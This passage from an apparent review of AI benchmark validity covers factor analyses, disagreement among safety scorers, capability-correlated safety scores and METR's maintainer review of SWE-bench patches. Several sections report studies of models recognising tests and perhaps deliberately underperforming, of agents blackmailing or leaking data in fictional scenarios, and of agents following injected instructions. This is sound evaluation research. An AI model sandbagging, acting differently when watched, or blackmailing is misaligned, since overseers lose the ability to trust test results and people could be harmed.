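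The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues has the same problem. They found that three factors explained 77 percent of the variation in models' abilities, compared with 47 percent for one factor, and interpreted the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. But the factors also correspond to how the benchmarks are graded. The four benchmarks in the first group use language models as graders. The two that define the second use a trained similarity score and a classifier, and the two that define the third use text matching. Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, ended up in the truthfulness group, possibly because of its grader. Regrading all the answers with one method would show which explanation is right.

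### BBQ as a test of reasoning

For individual benchmarks, Desai and colleagues used a relabelling statistic:

$$\text{average } |\rho| \text{ with the proposed label} - \text{average } |\rho| \text{ with the current label}$$

The vertical bars mean that the statistic ignores the sign of each correlation and uses only its strength. For BBQ accuracy, the statistic compares correlations with reasoning benchmarks to correlations with the other bias benchmarks. It was 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks. The researchers chose this comparison in advance because an older factor analysis, with different models, had also grouped BBQ with reasoning benchmarks.

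The bias test BBQ seems to depend on something other than bias, probably because its "unknown" answers call for careful reading. The same seems true of a second bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars and their answers are compared across race and sex. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may show larger gaps, and this test tracked knowledge benchmarks more closely than bias benchmarks (a statistic of 0.14).

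Desai and colleagues checked the method by applying it to OR-Bench, where the results clearly supported the benchmark's existing label, over-refusal. The BBQ result also held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

However, the statistic is relative. The other bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so almost any test scored by accuracy might have looked closer to reasoning benchmarks than to them. The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends heavily on reasoning, but weaker evidence that BBQ contains no information about bias, especially since it also has a separate bias score that developers report less often.

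### What a strong correlation can mean

High correlations among capability tests can also have several explanations. Models might have one general ability that helps with every test. Larger models might do better on all of them because they have more capacity and usually more training. Developers might train on much the same web pages and practice problems, so that a model with better data improves at everything. Or the tests might share a format that some models handle better than others. Correlations alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but an evaluator could investigate them by comparing models of the same size, using fresh items and changing the format.

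Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that correlations between tests appear when the items' difficulty produces enough variation among test takers. Among children aged 5 to 15, arithmetic and vocabulary scores rise together because older children are better at both. In a class of ten-year-olds, the correlation would be weaker. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they are more like the wider age group than the single class. The researchers acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, so reasoning and knowledge might be easier to tell apart among models of similar overall strength.

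### Factor models and the size of models

Psychologists explain correlations between tests with latent factor models, which describe many scores in terms of a few hidden abilities:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is a model's list of benchmark scores and $f$ its few hidden abilities, called factors. The loadings in $L$ measure how much each benchmark depends on each factor, and $e$ is the error specific to each benchmark. A factor with high loadings on every benchmark looks like general ability.

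Researchers usually find a single factor that accounts for much of the variance in models' scores across benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed twelve benchmarks and found that the largest factor accounted for 74.5 percent of their shared variance. The two results are not independent, because both analyses use scores published by Artificial Analysis.

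Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that this factor is often just a proxy for a language model's size. Psychologists' statistical models don't include size because human test-takers have no parameter count. Scaling laws do predict performance from size, but the version that Kearns criticises extracts abilities by a method that ignores measurement error, so a benchmark's quirks become part of the estimated abilities.

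Kearns combined the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model". In simplified form,

$$f = w \log n + u, \qquad x' = Lf + e$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters, $w$ states how strongly each ability depends on size, and $u$ is the part of ability that size doesn't explain. The transformed score $x'$ allows for guessing and for the fact that progress slows near the ceiling, so that a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than one from 50 to 55.

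Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. The average correlation between task groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what model size alone predicts. Most of the agreement between tasks therefore remains after accounting for model size.

| Factor model | Share of common variance in the largest factors |
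|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed scores, no size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores and size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and that including size reveals this. The middle row suggests otherwise, because the factor had already broken up once the scores were transformed, before size was added to the model. The apparent general ability may have been partly a result of fitting straight lines to curved relationships.

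Evidence on whether the combined model works better is mixed. It does better on measures that weigh fit against complexity, but slightly worse on measures of fit alone. When Kearns used it to predict scores on 19 task groups it had not seen, it had a lower error than the scaling-law method on 12 of them. The average difference in error was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from a single group.

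A factor that correlates closely with model size could still be a real ability. Children get better at both arithmetic and vocabulary as they grow older, and those improvements are real. Subtracting the effect of size makes sense for testing whether two benchmarks have anything in common beyond larger models doing better on both, but not for judging which model is more capable.

Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release dates explained about half the variation in the main factor, and adjusting for them lowered that factor's share of the variance by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure anything distinct. These benchmarks formed no factor of their own, but several factors together predicted their scores better than a single factor did, reducing the squared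 error by about 4 percent of the scores' variance.

The improvement reversed with some prediction methods. Where it did appear, it also appeared on the eight other benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the professional benchmarks are special. More likely, the whole set contains some information that one general score misses. There is no sign of a separate "economic" ability, but a buyer who wants to predict a particular benchmark score would still benefit from looking at more than the overall ranking.

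### Models that are not independent

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one such extra dimension. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two components that explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was roughly overall capability. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models. Coding and mathematics scores may have diverged in this analysis because of how one company trains its models, and might not diverge with a different selection of models.

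The problem is worse on open leaderboards. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard that Kearns used. Many were further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting each as a separate case makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the most popular model families.

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the scores. A structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark was one of the best at predicting held-out answers, although six unrelated factors did almost as well. A more flexible structure fitted the known answers best but predicted new ones much worse (AUC 0.77 versus 0.95). Researchers who choose the number of factors by fit alone can therefore end up describing chance patterns in their sample.

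Even a careful sample of models leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 53 independent models give a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.68. If models in the same family are so alike that each of the 31 families counts as only one observation, the interval widens to about 0.18 to 0.73. Desai and colleagues account for this similarity by resampling whole families to calculate their intervals.

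Individual items can also favour one model family. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark, describes a test for differential item functioning. The test compares models of similar overall ability and checks whether those from one developer pass an item more often than the rest. If they do, the item may depend on something other than the ability being measured, such as a developer's preferred way of declining requests.

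### Grading the benchmarks

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) use comparisons like these to grade the benchmarks themselves. They tested 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding, and calculated three measures.

Ranking consistency is a benchmark's average agreement with the others in its field. The researchers use Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The second measure, discriminability, is

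$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}{\text{average score}} \times \sqrt{\text{share of model pairs more than 2 points apart}}$$

The third measure, capability alignment, is based on inversions, cases where a smaller model solves a question that a larger one from the same family fails. It equals $e^{-12v}$, where $v$ is the share of comparisons that are inversions. In the overall grade, this measure has a weight of 0.4 and the other two have weights of 0.3 each, after consistency is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

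| Benchmark | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024 has the best overall grade of the 15 benchmarks and the lowest consistency. Its high discriminability comes partly from the formula. With only 30 problems, a difference of one problem counts as meaningful. The formula also divides the standard deviation by the average score, which favours hard tests. A standard deviation of 20 points gives 0.67 if the average is 30, but 0.29 if it is 70.

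Low alignment is more useful as a warning. SIQA's 0.23 means that smaller models beat larger ones in about 12 percent of comparisons, and the pattern appears in all four families. This may point to wrong answer keys or ambiguous questions, which someone could check by reading the questions and answers. But the measure assumes that larger models should do better, so a benchmark for a fault that gets worse with size would score low however well it measured that fault. Conversely, when every model fails a question, no smaller model beats a larger one, so a benchmark can score well simply by being too hard.

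Qian and colleagues also used their measures to select about 35 percent of the questions. The shorter tests ranked models much as the full ones did ($\tau$ of 0.93), but a random selection did nearly as well (0.91 ± 0.04). The main advantage over random selection was that rankings varied less when the researchers drew different samples of questions.

The consistency measure also lacks a discriminant check, because it compares a benchmark only with others in its own field. If nearly all capability tests correlate, as Desai and colleagues found, a knowledge test misclassified as a reasoning test would still get a good grade.

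Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge benchmarks is circular. They try to limit the problem by choosing widely used tests and adding two measures that need no reference test. But wide use is a poor substitute for validation. Psychologists usually compare a new test with one they have already validated, and AI researchers have hardly any validated tests to use. If five bias tests all measured careful reading instead of bias, they would agree well with one another, and a sixth that did measure bias would look faulty. Someone would have to read the items or compare the scores with how models behave outside the tests to discover the mistake.

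## Testing safety benchmarks

People can agree on the answer to a mathematics problem before a model sees it, but they often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, gave 13 open models the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, a benchmark of requests that AI companies' usage policies prohibit. They then graded the same answers with the scorers of five different benchmarks:

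| Scorer taken from | What it treats as unsafe | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial help with something a policy forbids | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

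All five benchmarks base their harm categories on the same kind of policy, and examining the answers alone can't establish which threshold is right. A company worried about its chatbot's tone might want HarmEval's scorer, while one worried about usable instructions for a crime might prefer JailbreakBench's. Such differences may help explain why Desai and colleagues found weak agreement among safety benchmarks with the same label.

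### Separating the prompts from the scorer

When each benchmark's scorer grades answers to that benchmark's own prompts, HarmEval rates 57 percent of answers unsafe and JailbreakBench 20 percent. HarmEval's rate could be higher because its prompts are more provocative or because its scorer is harsher. To separate these explanations, Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a crossed design, in which all five scorers graded answers to all five benchmarks' prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, and every scorer graded that same answer, so randomness in the models' answers can't explain why the scorers disagree.

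When the researchers kept the prompts and swapped the scorer, the share of unsafe answers had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points when they kept the scorer and swapped the prompts. They don't convert these figures into shares of the total variation, but squaring them suggests that the scorer accounts for about 70 percent of the two effects combined and the prompts for about 30 percent. This split is rough because both figures include cases where a particular scorer scores the answers to particular prompts unusually.

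The evidence that scorers matter more than prompts is fairly weak. Scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and several of these are modified versions of the same base models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. They also treat the scorer as a single unit, although it consists of a judge model, its instructions, a scale and a threshold. The experiment therefore can't show which of these causes the disagreement.

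JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most stable results across prompt sets, which the researchers attribute to its strict and explicit threshold. The stability may also come from the scorer rating few answers unsafe, which leaves less room for variation. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, so someone would have to check them against careful human judgments.

Changing the prompts or scorer had little effect on the ranks of the safest and least safe models. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests stayed among the four least safe. Ranks in the middle were less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions. Someone using the ranking to choose between two mid-ranked models is therefore more likely to be misled than someone using it to rule out the least safe ones.

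Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Different benchmarks' fraud rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.81 between fraud and other harms within the same benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's privacy ranking depended more on the benchmark than on anything specific to privacy. Hate and political campaigning showed the same pattern. Many of the disputed prompts fall between requests for information and requests for assistance, such as a question about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others check for steps that somebody could follow.

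Scores also vary with question format. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that removing the answer options from otherwise identical items raised scores by 4.8 points on BBQ and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The grading method also changed, from reading off the chosen option to using an AI judge, so the gaps can't be attributed to format alone. Using a grader that looked for typical refusal phrases would have changed the conclusions of four of five exploratory findings.

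Gringras also tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5 percent. But the scaffold had a large effect in some cases. One scaffold split each question among several calls to the model, most of which never received the answer options. On the same sycophancy items, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who tests a model without its scaffold therefore can't assume the score will still apply once the model is part of a product.

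### Rare harms and pass rates

Some harms are too rare for an ordinary benchmark to detect. If a model passes all 1,000 prompts in a test, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 0.3 percent. At that rate, ten million such requests would produce about 30,000 failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including one.

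Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and described three main limitations:

- **Narrow coverage.** They classed 170 benchmarks (81 percent) as testing only known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 searched for new variants of known risks, and just seven went further.
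- **Crude measures of risk.** Pass or failure rates were the main or only result in 166 benchmarks (79 percent). Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.
- **Chains of proxies.** A refusal rate stands in for behaviour in an artificial scenario, which in turn stands in for harm in the world. Halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm that users experience. In 143 benchmarks (68 percent), the model responds only once, although real conversations often continue.

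The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and say that their counts should be read as trends rather than exact figures. A fixed test of known risks is still worth running because a new model may bring back an old fault, but passing it is weak evidence about risks the test doesn't cover.

Safety engineers usually describe risk in terms of how likely a failure is and how severe its consequences would be. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same, starting with how often people make each kind of request:

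$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on a safety benchmark and a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column applies their formula to the figures they give:

| Type of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Answered, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
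| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

Their published results for the last two rows are about 1,150 and 120, apparently because they swapped the two prevalence figures. With either set of numbers, similar refusal rates lead to very different amounts of exposure. The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's prompts. It also ignores severity, so it doesn't show that sexual content matters about 800 times as much as self-harm.

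To account for severity, Yu and colleagues recommend scales with an established basis, like those that doctors use for injuries. They also propose safety margins. An evaluator could assume that the failure rate will be higher in use than in the test, just as engineers design structures to withstand more than the expected load. Other proposals include listing the risks a benchmark leaves out, using automated attacks to search for unknown failures, recording the exact version of the judge, and asking affected communities whether the scenarios match harms they experience.

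Exposure estimates and ordinary scores measure different things. In the review's own demonstration, Yu and colleagues estimated that, for conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts, the potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that OpenAI's product reaches 59 percent of the relevant teenagers and Anthropic's reaches 3 percent. The estimate could help a regulator decide what to investigate first, but it would mislead a parent who wants to know which model is safer.

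### The claim that safety scores track capability

Even a carefully graded safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, warned that companies could then present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. They gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. The score is a weighted sum of the standardised results, with the weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer. These are some of the results for 26 chat models:

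| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (answers that people prefer) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, where the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, where the text leaves it open | −0.37 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge), biology | −0.88 |

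For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. Jailbreak benchmarks, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, were among the exceptions.

A strong negative correlation can also mean that a benchmark measures capability. WMDP consists of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model gets a higher safety score for answering fewer of them correctly. It is essentially a knowledge test with the sign reversed. It can still be useful, since a developer may well want to know how much dangerous knowledge a model has.

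Sometimes a different scoring rule can separate safety from capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, consists of two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = E[(p_c - c)^2] + E[p_c(1-p_c)]$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p_c$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first appears better calibrated because lower scores are better. In Ren and colleagues' data for chat models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure based only on the first part correlated at 0.20.

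### An audit with more models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In R-Judge, a model decides whether an agent's recorded actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The study covered up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. Only 18 models completed all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and only five completed AgentDojo.

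The audit revealed a flaw in R-Judge's main metric, F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69 without reading the records. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below 0.69, even though they could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

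How closely R-Judge tracks capability also depends on the metric. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between how well 18 models recognised harmless records in R-Judge and how well they did on AgentHarm. Earlier, with only seven models, those that did better at recognising harmless records had tended to do worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

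They also compared capability, measured by MMLU and GPQA, with two safety tests outside the four benchmarks. One uses fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. With 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, and among the 19 new models alone it was 0.07. The other test uses jailbreaks, and its correlation with capability rose from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41.

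Neither change is statistically clear. The interval for the change in the blackmail and leaking test runs from −0.25 to 0.78, so the relationship may not have weakened. Wang and colleagues also decided to add models after seeing earlier results, and the larger panel includes the models that prompted the question, so it isn't a fresh test of the original finding.

Looking at one developer at a time removes some of the differences between companies' training methods. Six developers had at least four models:

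| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | 0.26 | −0.14 | |

The individual figures are very uncertain. With only four models, a perfect inverse ranking like Mistral's would occur by chance one time in 24. But models of similar capability from different developers differed greatly. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99 percent of decisions, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 19 percent. This gap is hard to explain if such tests measure only general capability, though MMLU and GPQA may miss abilities that matter in these scenarios.

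AgentHarm had the strongest link to an outside test. After adjustment for capability, its scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models (95 percent interval 0.17 to 0.97). This is some evidence that both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests. The result doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general, and AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaking was only 0.13. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval for the jailbreak correlation would include zero.

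The audit limits the claim by Ren and colleagues but doesn't refute it. The two studies used different models and mostly different benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues had already found that scores on many safety tests do not rise with capability. The audit adds evidence that whether they rise depends on the metric and the models. A correlation measured on open models in 2024 can't be assumed to hold for later ones, especially if developers have since changed their safety training.

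### When safety depends on skill

More capable models should do better on a benchmark that tests whether they notice danger. For example, an agent that understands databases is better able to see that a command would delete a customer's data. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores. That is about what one would expect from a good test of recognising danger, so it is not evidence that R-Judge is invalid.

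shash42 raised a related objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the *Safetywashing* results. Newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection and might not persist in later models. The purpose of measuring them was to find out which safety problems are likely to remain as models improve, so that researchers can concentrate on those.

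This is a reasonable use of the correlations, but it concerns research priorities more than validity. A high correlation undermines a developer's claim to have made special progress on safety, because a more capable model would probably have scored higher anyway. The new model may still make fewer dangerous mistakes. To support the claim of special progress, the developer could compare versions of the same model with and without the new safety method. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will stick to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, and prefer tests that separate safety from capability by design.

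A low correlation does not guarantee quality either. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a common measure of general ability. The low figure may reflect a real difference between capability and the inclination to behave safely, but a very noisy test could give the same result.

A model can also appear safe because it lacks skill. AgentHarm gives a model a better safety score if it tries to do something harmful and fails than if it succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, but was the worst at recognising harmless actions in R-Judge. Its AgentHarm score alone can't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or tried them and failed. Reporting refusals and failed attempts separately would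 help, because a more capable version of the model may succeed where this one failed.

### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance, and that newer models tend to be better at it. Recognising a test could distort scores in either direction. A model might behave well because it suspects somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. In tests of dangerous abilities, it might deliberately do worse than it can.

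A model may be able to recognise a test without using that ability. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether a record came from a test, a question that a model might never consider during an ordinary task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of test recognition they measured.

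*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. Every model studied did worse in the tests, contrary to the usual worry that tests make models look too safe. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted results in opposite directions. Some of the apparent safety failures may therefore have come from models misunderstanding the test's purpose. Other models could still behave better in tests than in real use.

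*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), argues that developers should report how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it happens. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised tests more often than the company's earlier models did, but according to cheema it gave little or no estimate of the effect. Without an estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down. Outside researchers would struggle to estimate the effect themselves, because a comparison like Hsu and Arnesen's requires records of real use that developers rarely share.

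## Comparing scores with results outside the test

The Beck Depression Inventory is a multiple-choice questionnaire about symptoms of depression. To validate it, psychologists have compared its scores with clinicians' diagnoses and checked whether answers to its question about suicide predict later attempts. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of criterion validity, with the diagnosis or the later attempt as the criterion. Criterion validity is "concurrent" if researchers measure the score and the criterion at about the same time, and "predictive" if they measure the score first.

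People often skip this step with AI. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) points out that researchers have worked hard on scoring the quality of chatbot conversations but have hardly examined whether better scores go with better business results. Marketing research gives reason for caution, since customers' satisfaction scores do not reliably predict what they buy.

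### How an outcome study works

Researchers first choose an outcome that matches the claim. For the claim that a model "resolves real software issues", they could ask whether a project's maintainers would merge the model's patch into the project's code. They could instead check whether users stop reporting the bug, which would be closer to what people care about but might take months.

The people who judge the outcome should not know the benchmark score or which model did the work, because either could influence them. Even then, their judgments will be somewhat inconsistent, so the researchers need to know how often the same judges accept work already known to be good. Otherwise, a poor match between score and outcome might only reflect inconsistent judging.

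The last step is to compare levels, rankings and trends separately. Suppose three successive models pass the tests on 40, 60 and 80 percent of issues, and maintainers would merge 20, 30 and 40 percent of their patches. The test scores rank the models correctly, but they are twice as high as the merge rates and rise twice as fast. They would be good enough for choosing a model, but using them to estimate how much work it can take over would give a large overestimate.

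### What maintainers thought of passing patches

In March 2026, METR published a study of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

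The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, apparently 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. They worked on GitHub, as they would with real contributions, and METR did not tell them who had written each patch. For each patch, they accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how much progress it made towards a mergeable patch. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. The reviews of the 31 failed patches were a check on this assumption and largely supported it.

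METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, although they rated about 85 percent as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable. METR used the 68 percent as its baseline:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of patches accepted}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50 percent. If half the patches are good and maintainers recognise 68 percent of good patches, they will accept 34 percent of the total, assuming they never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10 percent of the bad ones, the same 34 percent would mean that only about 41 percent of the patches were good, so the adjustment may slightly overstate the share of good patches.

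On average, the share of issues solved was 34.9 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests, or 24.2 points lower after the adjustment. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of issues and that maintainers accepted patches for about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

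Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the reported problem, despite passing the tests. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to solve the issue. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

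### A firm gap and an uncertain trend

METR repeated the comparison in several ways. The second column below shows how many points higher the test results were than the maintainers' verdicts. The third shows how much faster the test results rose. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Patches included | Gap in points | Difference in points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
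| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is about four standard errors or more in every row. METR's standard errors leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is considerable with only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 55 to 81 percent. Redoing the adjustment with those two values gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points, so a gap remains across that range, though its size is uncertain. The pytest figure is harder to interpret because a single maintainer reviewed all of that project's patches and may be strict.

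The trend is much weaker evidence. It is based on five models, and the main estimate is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the top model on the benchmark when it came out, cuts the estimate by more than half. For scikit-learn, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

Even a real difference in trend would not necessarily mean that newer models are better at passing tests than at writing acceptable code. Suppose maintainers always accepted 58 percent of passing patches. If the test score rose from 30 to 66 percent, the share of all patches accepted would rise from about 17 to 38 percent. The gap between the two would grow from 13 to 28 points with no change in the quality of the passing patches.

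There is only weak evidence on whether maintainers would rank the models differently from the tests. METR estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first on both measures, with a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. GPT-5 ranked second on the tests, with 39 minutes, but tied for last on the maintainers' verdicts, with 2 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks vary too little in length. Still, GPT-5's lower rank with maintainers is consistent with METR's separate observation that its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

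The agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better prompting might fix many of the faults, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches. The study covers only one harness and part of one benchmark. The maintainers had none of the automatic checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognised some of the human patches from their own projects. If that made them more willing to accept those patches, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap too wide. An instruction to ignore missing tests favoured the agents.

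### Medical exams and patient records

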